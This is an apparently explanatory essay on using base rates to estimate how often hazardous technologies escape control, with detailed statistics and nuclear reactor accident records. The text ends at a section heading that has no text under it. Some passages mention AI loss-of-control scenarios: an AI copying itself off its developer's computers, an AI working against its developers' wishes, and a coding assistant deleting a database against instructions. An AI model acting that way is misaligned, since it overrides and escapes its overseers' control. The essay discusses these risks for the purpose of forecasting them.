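# Base rates for losing control of hazardous technologies, and what they imply about AI catastrophe

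## What is a base rate, and what does it mean to lose control of a technology?

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred, per case or per unit of activity, in a defined set of past cases called the reference class. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a car insurer, which might price a policy by counting accidents among all drivers in one city, then narrow the reference class by age or type of car. Hazardous technologies have base rates too. Reactors have melted down, pathogens have infected the people who study them, and computer worms have spread further than their creators planned. Some researchers use such records to estimate the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI systems and that a catastrophe will follow, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

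### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case at hand. The standard example is in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated the team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

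Fox had known about the other teams but still wrote down much the same guess as everyone else. Kahneman calls the close match between the base rate and the outcome a fluke, but the base rate did put the forecast in roughly the right range, which knowledge of the project had not done.

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency. Kahneman and Tversky separated "singular" information, which concerns the case itself, from "distributional" information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. They argued that people rely too heavily on singular information, which leads planners to underestimate time and cost, an error they named the planning fallacy. Part of the cause is that planners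 consider possible setbacks one at a time, and each looks unlikely, even though ten independent setbacks with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs. A safety engineer can make the same mistake when working through the ways a plant might fail.

Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to combine the reference class with what they knew about the case. Their procedure starts with the average of the reference class and moves towards the expert's estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. The forecast is $m + k(e - m)$, where $m$ is the class average, $e$ is the expert's estimate, and $k$ runs from 0 for worthless estimates to 1 for perfect ones. For the textbook team, $m$ was 8.5 years and $e$ was 2 years, so an illustrative $k$ of 0.3 would have given a forecast of about six and a half years.

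The 1977 report used the terms "internal approach" and "external approach". Kahneman credits the later labels, "inside view" and "outside view", to joint work with Tversky, but Dan Lovallo, a business strategy researcher, recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman came up with them in about 1993. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, published in 1993, traces overoptimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique.

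### Evidence that base rates improve forecasts

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically. The largest trial since then began in 2003, when Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large government projects. Planners look up how far similar projects went over budget and adjust their own budgets for it. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The comparison is loose, because the government no longer held records of the older projects and the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury study. A larger budget is also harder to exceed, and Park notes the worry that managers will spend a reserve because they have it. The fall shows that a bias shrank, but not that planners became better at telling risky projects from safe ones.

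Most other tests also support reference class forecasting. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with the usual project forecasting techniques on real projects and found that it performed best for both cost and time. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that a full reference class worked better than a few analogies familiar to the investor. That result is relevant to AI, where people often argue from one favourite precedent. However, Themsen, in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, concluded that reference class forecasting made the cost estimates of public megaprojects less accurate.

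Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from outside project planning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events for a US intelligence research agency. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, including Tetlock, trained a program to detect whether a forecaster's written reasons mentioned a comparison class. One question was whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. Some forecasters speculated about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

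Forecasters who used reference classes more often were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment data, which corresponds to about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. This may be because careful forecasters use base rates and also do other things that improve their accuracy. The Good Judgment Project also assigned forecasters to training at random, and Karvetski and colleagues found that training was associated with a gain in accuracy of 0.09 standard deviations, half the gain from working in a team. But the training also taught other techniques, so this figure does not isolate the effect of base rates.

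All of these forecasts concerned events that had many precedents and whose outcomes were known within months or years, and neither is true of an AI catastrophe. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view but acknowledges that it may miss extreme outcomes without precedent. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. This is an extreme form of the reference class problem, which is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the right one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff nevertheless collected reference classes for AI as a starting point. On this view, even a wide spread of base rates is informative, because it shows which comparison a person must rely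 on to reach a high or low estimate.

Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy for problems that look unique was to use a quantity that can be compared across cases. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products went over budget are easier to compare than their development costs. Similarly, nobody can count past technological catastrophes of the size in question, but the smaller failures that might lead to one are common enough to count. The 2019 tournament included a question about whether a nuclear event rated 3 or higher on the international severity scale, which runs to 7, would occur between the end of May and the end of August.

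### Four stages of losing control

Loss of control means that a technology acts or spreads in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Discussions of it often conflate four things that happen at very different rates.

An escape is a breach of the barrier meant to contain the technology, whether or not harm follows. If a laboratory worker catches the virus under study, that is an escape, even if the worker recovers and infects nobody. Spread beyond recall occurs when the operators can no longer return the technology to containment, for example because the worker has infected strangers on a train. Failure to regain control means that wider efforts, such as quarantine and vaccination, have also failed to stop the spread. Catastrophic harm is a very large number of deaths, which may or may not result.

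A technology can pass one stage and never reach another. A computer worm can circulate for years, beyond recall, and remain only a nuisance. A reactor can do great damage in a day although nothing in it reproduces. So a list of laboratory infections is not by itself evidence of how often pandemics occur, and a record free of catastrophes is only weak evidence of how often containment fails.

People also use "loss of control" for quite different kinds of events. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveys how several industries use the phrase. In the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. In defence it can mean an accident in air combat or an enemy seizing a weapon.

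The relevant base rates are those of accidents. Theft and deliberate misuse are excluded, though they add to the total danger from a technology. A thief who steals a pathogen has taken control of it, a state that uses one as a weapon is exercising control, and the frequency of such acts depends on how many people want to commit them. In a borderline case, such as a computer worm that is released on purpose but spreads much further than its author planned, the unplanned spread counts as loss of control. An AI system that works against its developers' wishes also counts, because no human intended the result, even though the system's behaviour may look deliberate. The theft of AI software and a criminal's use of an obedient model do not count.

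### Degrees of control loss in AI

Official definitions of losing control of AI place its start at different stages. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control concerns humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this covers a coding assistant that recently deleted a company's database against instructions. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large international panel, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a condition that no AI system now on the market would meet.

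Stix and colleagues respond by dividing loss of control into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works, identified 40 scenarios of AI loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They set the lower boundary between degrees at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government has used for cyberattacks of national importance. They set the upper boundary at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the boundaries, four were cases of human extinction, and none fell below the lower boundary. The degrees correspond roughly to the four stages as follows.

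| Degree | Definition in Stix and colleagues | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, below about $1.4 billion, that is easy to contain | Escape, with control soon regained |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that is difficult and costly, but possible, to contain | Escape, then usually spread beyond recall or a long failure to regain control; catastrophe in the worst cases |
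| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | All four, with control never regained |

The fit is imperfect because the degrees measure damage and the stages describe what has happened. An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's computers and did nothing else would be a serious escape, but its monetary damage would barely make it a Deviation. Some cases of Bounded loss of control would be catastrophes and others would not. An AI-made pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity before doctors stopped it would still be "bounded". The scheme also scores persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the two scores can't vary independently. They reserve the phrase "loss of control" for the two upper degrees. Using that definition for a base rate would discard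 most of the useful data, since minor escapes are the events that happen often enough to count.

### From escapes to catastrophes

A short formula connects the countable events to the feared one:

expected catastrophes = exposure × escape rate × escalation probability

or $C = N \times r \times p$. Exposure, $N$, is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of laboratories multiplied by the years they operate. The escape rate, $r$, is the number of escapes per unit of exposure. The escalation probability, $p$, is the chance that an escape, once it has happened, grows into a catastrophe. Where an accident moves through the stages in order, $p$ is itself a product: the chance of spread beyond recall given an escape, times the chance of failing to regain control given that spread, times the chance of catastrophic harm given that failure. The result, $C$,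 is an expected number of events, and when it is far below one it nearly equals the probability of at least one catastrophe.

The historical record provides much better evidence for $N$ and $r$ than for $p$. Operators can often report $N$, and $r$ can be estimated by counting incidents and allowing for unreported ones. But no technology has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity, so there are no past cases from which to calculate $p$ for such an event, and most of the disagreement about AI is about this factor. Averages can also mislead. If the laboratories with the most escapes handle the mildest pathogens, multiplying the average escape rate by the average escalation probability will overstate the danger. Calculating $N \times r \times p$ separately for each kind of laboratory and adding the results avoids this error.

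The units of $r$ matter as much as its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 facilities run for 20 years and have four escapes between them. That is one escape every five years across all the facilities, or one per 500 years of operation at a single facility. If we instead count the whole industry as one case, that case includes an escape, so the rate is 100%. An emergency planner needs the yearly figure, which will double if the number of facilities doubles, even though each is as safe as before. A regulator deciding whether to license one more facility needs the figure per facility-year.

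The rate per technology is the share of inventions judged dangerous in advance that went on to cause a given outcome. It suits a technology with little operating history, but there are few cases, and someone has to decide which inventions looked dangerous. Freitas-Groff keeps separate figures for the risk over ten years, over fifty years and per event, because a yearly chance suits asteroid impacts but not the arrival of an invention, which happens once. Converting between these figures requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. A constant yearly chance of 0.1% comes to about 5% over fifty years, but this conversion would not hold if the risk were concentrated in the first few years after an invention. For AI, the unit of exposure could be companies, models or hours of operation, and the hours can grow a hundredfold while the number of companies stays the same.

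## How is a rate estimated from few events or none?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of facility has had three accidental releases in 12,000 site-years of operation. The escape rate is then 3/12,000, or 0.00025 per site-year, which means one release every 4,000 years at a single site. But three is a small number, and with different luck it could easily have been one or five. Statisticians usually allow for this with the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is $r$ and the exposure is $N$, the chance of exactly $k$ events is

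$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-rN}(rN)^k}{k!}$$

If the true rate were 0.00025, the 12,000 site-years would produce exactly three releases only 22% of the time, none 5% of the time, and six or more 8% of the time.

Reversing this calculation gives a 95% interval for the rate. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of three or more releases is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. These rates correspond to 0.62 and 8.77 expected releases, so the interval runs from about 0.00005 to 0.0007 per site-year, with the upper end 14 times the lower. With ten times the data and the same rate (30 releases in 120,000 site-years), the interval would run from 0.00017 to 0.00036, with the upper end about twice the lower.

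The choice of denominator affects both the rate and its uncertainty. Suppose the 12,000 site-years came from 400 sites that each ran for 30 years, and the releases happened at three different sites.

| Unit of exposure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-year | 3 in 12,000 | 0.025% | 0.005% to 0.07% |
| Site, over 30 years | 3 in 400 | 0.75% | 0.15% to 2.2% |
| Technology | 1 in 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |

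The figures per site-year and per site contain nearly the same information, since 30 years at 0.025% a year comes to 0.75%. Counting per technology discards most of that information and leaves an interval that excludes almost no possible rate. Only adding other technologies would narrow that interval.

### When nothing has happened yet

For the worst outcomes the count is usually zero, and the observed rate of 0/n is too low. Medicine has the same problem with new operations and drugs. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications that a simple formula, the rule of three, bounds the risk. If an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$. The chance of no event in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability per trial. Setting this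 equal to 0.05 and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good for $n$ above 30 and slightly too high for smaller $n$.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability, which people often mistake for an estimate. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects another misreading, that at most three events will occur in the next $n$ trials. If the true probability were $3/n$, a second run of $n$ trials would bring more than three events about 35% of the time.

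Another problem, which Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that pessimism compounds when people combine several such ceilings. If the escape rate and the escalation probability each have an independent 5% chance of exceeding their ceilings, both will do so only 0.25% of the time. The product of the two ceilings is therefore much more extreme than a 95% limit.

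Quigley and colleagues propose $2/(5n)$ as a point estimate instead. They apply it to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1 in 100. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. This seems too generous, since a hospital with the national rate would also have no such deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time.

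Bayesian methods give a point estimate by starting from a prior, a distribution of belief about $p$ before seeing the data. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), which acts like a record of $a$ events in $a+b$ imaginary trials. After $n$ real trials without an event, the chance of one on the next trial is $a/(a+b+n)$. Laplace's rule starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and gives $1/(n+2)$. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives $0.5/(n+1)$. Someone who already thinks the event is rare can choose a prior with a low average, such as Beta(1, 99) for an event expected once in 100 trials.

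The methods compare as follows for 20 trials without an event, such as 20 past inventions that people feared would lead to catastrophe.

| Method | Formula | Result for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/n | 0% |
| Rule of three (a ceiling) | 3/n | 15% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 4.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(n + 1) | 2.4% |
| Quigley and colleagues | 2/(5n) | 2.0% |
| Prior average of 1 in 100, Beta(1, 99) | 1/(n + 100) | 0.8% |
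| Prior average of 1 in 1,000, Beta(1, 999) | 1/(n + 1,000) | 0.1% |

Even without the ceiling, estimates from the same record differ by a factor of 46, and the gap matters more over longer periods. The chance of at least one event in the next 20 trials is 49% under Laplace's rule, 29% under the Jeffreys prior and 2% under the prior average of 1 in 1,000. Twenty trials without an event can't settle which estimate is right, because they are strong evidence only against high values of $p$. They would occur 98% of the time if $p$ were 1 in 1,000, 82% of the time if it were 1 in 100, and still 39% of the time if it were 4.5%.

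More trials without an event would lower all the estimates but leave the ratios between them almost unchanged. When $n$ is large, the formula $a/(a+b+n)$ is close to $a/n$, so Laplace's rule gives about twice the Jeffreys estimate whether the record has 20 trials or 20 million. Observed events narrow the gap, and with ten events in 1,000 trials the two estimates differ by about 5%. If a catastrophe might have killed the people who would record it, an empty record is even weaker evidence of a low rate, because of observation selection effects.

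Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) conclude in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that analysts should put what they know into the prior, because the priors meant to be neutral disagree with one another and are unrealistic. For example, a prior that is symmetric around 0.5 implies a 50% chance that a rare accident happens in more than half of trials. The rule of three has the same problem, because its upper bound closely matches the one from Laplace's uniform prior. Tuyl and colleagues show that most other common "non-informative" priors do not lead to the rule.

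Winkler and colleagues illustrate their advice with a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. If the prior for the new agent's risk has an average of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance of being below 0.75%, the estimate after 167 patients is 0.022%.

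But that estimate is oddly low. It is only about a seventh of the old agent's risk, although 167 patients on the old agent would also have had no reactions 78% of the time. The estimate drops this far on so little evidence because the prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero. Another prior with the same average but a different shape can give a very different estimate from the same 167 patients.

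Using the ceiling as a cautious estimate of one risk can also lead to underestimating another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-positive rate gave her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder. Using a prior based on knowledge of the test and medical advice gave a 5.3% chance.

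### Choosing the trial and the starting rate

A year of operation is a natural trial for a reactor, but for a new technology someone has to choose what counts as a trial. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) shows how much that choice can affect estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Someone who applied Laplace's rule with one-year trials in 1956, when AI research began, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. With two-year trials the ten-year figure would have been 83%, and with monthly trials 99%. The essay *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* likewise argues that the rule tends to overestimate the probability of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the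 first time step.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, modify the formula so that the result no longer depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. If no event has occurred in $n$ years, their rule gives a chance of $m/(m+n)$ that one will occur in the next $m$ years. After 20 years without an event, it gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten. The rule still does not account for other reasons to think an event unlikely, so after a single year without one, it gives a 50% chance of an event in the next year.

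Davidson's semi-informative priors address this by making the starting rate a separate choice. The method has four inputs:

- the date from which to count;
- the definition of a trial;
- the first-trial probability, or the chance of success on the first attempt;
- the number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures reduce the estimate.

If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $n$ failed trials the chance of success on the next is

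$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $N$ is a number of trials, not an exposure, and the number of virtual successes is the $a$ of the beta distribution. Davidson chooses between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes by asking which updates look reasonable. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with 0.1. The prior for the contrast agent had 0.042 virtual successes, which is why the estimate fell so steeply.

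The first-trial probability has much more influence on the forecast, and Davidson estimates it from several reference classes. Technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build suggest a figure between 1/3000 and 1/50 a year. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures this list leaves out. Inventions that transformed work and society suggest a figure below 1/130, assuming there have been two in history. Notable mathematical conjectures have been resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. This class has the best data but is the least similar to AGI. As a check, Davidson applies the method to ten other ambitious technologies now in development, and finds that a figure above 1/100 would imply implausibly many breakthroughs per decade.

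Davidson calls each of these arguments fairly weak, and settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. The low end of the range gives 1.5% and the high end about 9%. The 64 years without AGI contribute little to the low figures. Someone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 would mostly be relying on a belief, formed before the research began, that it would take centuries.

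A trial can also be defined by growth in effort. Davidson counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and sets the first-trial probability so that the forecast would stay the same if AI research had grown at a typical 4.3% a year. Because the number of AI papers had grown at about 11% a year, each year contains more trials, and the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system instead raises the estimate to about 15%, though part of that rise comes from a later starting date.

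The same procedure can estimate accident rates, with an escape or a catastrophe in place of a success. It usefully makes the assumptions visible but leaves out some of the best evidence. Davidson acknowledges that the method ignores how close the technology already is and unrealistically assumes a constant chance per trial.

### Four ways the simple estimate fails

All these formulas assume a complete count, a stable rate, independent trials, and a category fixed in advance. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate can be off by more than the interval indicates.

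Under-reporting makes the estimated rate too low. If operators report only one release in four, the three known releases imply about 12 real ones, and the rate is 0.001 per site-year. That is above the 95% interval, which accounts for chance but not for missing reports. The same correction applies when no events have been reported. After 100 trials without a reported event, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 3%, but if only one event in four is reported, the ceiling is 12%. When reporting improves, a technology that is getting safer can also appear to be getting more dangerous.

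**A changing rate.** Suppose all three releases happened in the first 4,000 site-years, before operators learned to prevent them. The early rate was 0.00075 per site-year. There were no releases in the next 8,000 site-years, so the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 0.0004 for that period. The overall average of 0.00025 describes neither period well. But luck could have produced this pattern, since three releases at a constant rate would all fall in the first third of the record about 4% of the time.

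Growth can push the rate up instead. If failures arise from interactions between pairs of sites, going from ten sites to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. That is 110 times as many possible failures for ten times as many sites, so even the rate per site is 11 times higher. An average from the early years would underestimate the later rate.

If one batch of faulty valves caused all three releases, the record contains only one independent event, and the rate of such events is about 0.00008 per site-year, with an interval from 0.000002 to 0.0005. The next batch might also cause several releases at once, so the yearly total will vary far more than the Poisson model predicts. Shared causes also weaken layers of protection. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million if they are independent. If one in ten of the first barrier's failures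 comes from something that also disables the second, such as a power cut, they will fail together about once in 10,000. A record without failures is also weaker evidence when flaws are shared. A thousand copies of one program that run for a year without trouble may amount to little more than one trial if they all have the same flaw.

Choosing the start date or category after seeing the events can inflate the estimated rate. Suppose all three releases happened in the last ten of the 30 years, and an analyst counts only those ten because the problem seemed to begin then. The exposure drops to 4,000 site-years and the estimated rate triples, although nothing about the sites has changed. Choosing a category this way can have the same effect. If 20 equally safe technologies each have a 5% chance of looking unusually dangerous by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and people will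 study that one.

Davidson's forecasts also shift with the start date. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, 9% if it starts in 1956, and 0.2% if it starts in 5000 BC. The rationale for the 5000 BC start is that people have always tried to automate work, but this count gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress instead, the 5000 BC start gives 5%.

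### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can help estimate a rate when there have been few or no accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme for this called accident sequence precursor analysis. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident and to a 1978 review of an early reactor risk study. The review recommended more use of operating data. The programme is still running, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

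The method estimates the probability that each event would have led to reactor core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one backup generator fails to start. Analysts enter these failures into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, which is called the conditional core damage probability. If inspectors find a broken generator but nothing else has gone wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while the generator was out of action. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. One of the NRC's precursors from 2024 was an oil leak from an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant, caused by a failed gasket.

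Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of accidents. In an invented example, 12,000 site-years produced no accidents but 40 near misses. Thirty had a 0.1% chance of becoming an accident, eight had a 1% chance and two had a 10% chance. The sum is 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.31 expected accidents, or about 0.000026 per site-year. The rule of three, which ignores near misses, would show only that the rate was probably below 0.00025 per site-year.

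The extra precision comes from the model of what would have happened next. In the example, two events supply almost two-thirds of the total, and giving each a 30% chance of becoming an accident would more than double the estimated rate. The analysts must know which safeguards remained and how likely each was to fail, including the chance that whatever disabled the first safeguard would also disable the rest. An event that exposes a route to disaster that the model omits may be scored too low. The NRC uses its findings to correct the models, but this helps only with routes that past events have exposed.

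Near misses must also be reported and sorted consistently. US plants must file reports on certain events, and 100 to 200 of these now get a full initial review each year, which screens out about 85%. The screening criteria date from 1988 and have changed since, so a change in the number of precursors may partly reflect the revised criteria. Other technologies rarely have such reporting or a tested model of each facility. Without them, a long list of near misses shows that safeguards are under strain, but estimating an accident rate from it requires guessing how close each one came to an accident.

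## How often have nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons escaped control?

Before any power reactor had melted down, engineers calculated how often reactors would fail, so nuclear power is a rare case where we can compare predicted accident rates with actual ones. Reactors have melted down more often than most of those calculations implied. But no accident with reactors or weapons has come anywhere near killing a tenth of humanity.

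### How often reactor cores have melted

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, the core can melt and release radioactive material into the reactor building and sometimes beyond it. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts four core melts at power reactors: Chapelcross in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). The world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011, which gives one melt per 3,700 reactor-years. At that rate, 443 reactors would have about three more melts in 25 years, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.7.

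Rose and Sweeting left out military and experimental reactors, and they counted the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight accidents, treating the Fukushima cores separately, adding two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, and leaving out Chapelcross. The book chapter *General Conclusions* uses a count of 11, which matches Raju's eight plus Chapelcross and two early experimental plants in California and Michigan.

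| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 1,200 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted three times | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 970 |
| *General Conclusions*, with early plants | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 730 |

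The intervals come from the Poisson method. The last two are too narrow because that method treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent. Counting all three, as Raju does, is the right way to calculate an average rate per reactor, since each reactor's years of operation are also in the denominator. But Fukushima should count as one event when judging how much chance could have affected the record. The choice of count changes the rate by a factor of about three, which is less than the factor of nine spanned by the interval around Rose and Sweeting's figure.

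Smaller accidents are much less well documented. Governments must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about significant events, but the agency keeps the reports public for only 12 months. Rose and Sweeting therefore relied on a list from the *Guardian* newspaper and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Sovacool's list has 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. The data can't show whether American reactors had more accidents or American sources reported more of them.

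Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, compiled their own list of accidents from published literature and measured frequency in calendar time instead of reactor-years. They found that a randomly chosen five-year period had a 14% chance of containing an accident somewhere in the world at level 7, the top of the international severity scale, and a 67% chance of containing one at level 4 or above. If the risk were constant, these figures would mean yearly chances of about 3% and 20%. They describe the past well enough, but they average over decades in which the number of reactors grew from a handful to more than 400.

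### What the designers predicted

Early estimates of the risk of a major reactor accident were mostly guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 government study that polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year. Raju recounts that General Electric reached the same figure in 1966 by assuming that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail together, expecting each to fail once in a hundred years, and multiplying the three probabilities.

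The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called the Rasmussen report after the physicist who directed it, turned this reasoning into a formal method, probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the combinations of failures that could lead to a core melt, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. According to the commission's own history, the report's summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. After an outside review, the commission announced in 1978 that it no longer considered the report's estimates of overall risk reliable.

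The method survived, and regulators and manufacturers still use it. The figures below are those that Raju and Rose and Sweeting collected.

| Prediction or target | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| German study of 1980 and US study of 1990 | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 |
| US regulator's goal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Indian guideline for new plants | 1 in 100,000 |
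| EPR, a French design | 1 in 1.4 million |
| AP1000, an American design | 1 in 2 million |
| VVER at Kudankulam, a Russian design | 1 in 10 million |

The record contradicts some of these figures more than others. At the Rasmussen rate, the expected number of core melts worldwide by the end of 2011 was 0.74, and there was less than a 1% chance of the four that Rose and Sweeting counted. But Rasmussen's team had studied American reactors, and the United States had one melt at a commercial reactor in 3,731 reactor-years. The chance of that at the predicted rate was about 17%. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the serial number of Rasmussen's report, concluded from experience before Chernobyl and Fukushima that the core-melt figure could not be too low.

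The regulator's goal of 1 in 10,000 is harder to reject than the figures of one in a million or less, which are far too low to fit the record of reactors that have actually run. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) notes that a rate of 1 in 10,000 implies about one accident in the industry's history, whereas there were three to five. Even at that rate, four or more accidents would occur about 6% of the time.

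Raju traces much of the error to the assumption that failures are independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each failed independently in one year out of ten, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. There may be subtler errors too. The usual calculation of core damage frequency multiplies the rate of dangerous events by the chance that the plant's protections fail to stop them. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) shows that the result is too optimistic when analysts set that chance equal to the share of time the protections are out of service, as they often do.

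Risk analysts reply that the method is sound and that critics misread its results. Many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so the analysts say they shouldn't be compared with a record that includes tsunamis. Even so, it is wrong to quote the results of these assessments as the overall chance of an accident. The analysts' argument also doesn't explain the figures for the EPR and the AP1000, which are supposed to include external hazards.

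The predictions may also have been too optimistic about what happens after a core melts. The manufacturers of the EPR and the AP1000 calculate that only 11% or 12% of core-damage accidents would release a large amount of radioactivity. By Raju's count, five of the eight actual accidents did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer designs, because Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building they have, and at Three Mile Island the containment held most of the dangerous material. But the three reactors behind the Fukushima releases did have containment.

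### Are newer reactors safer?

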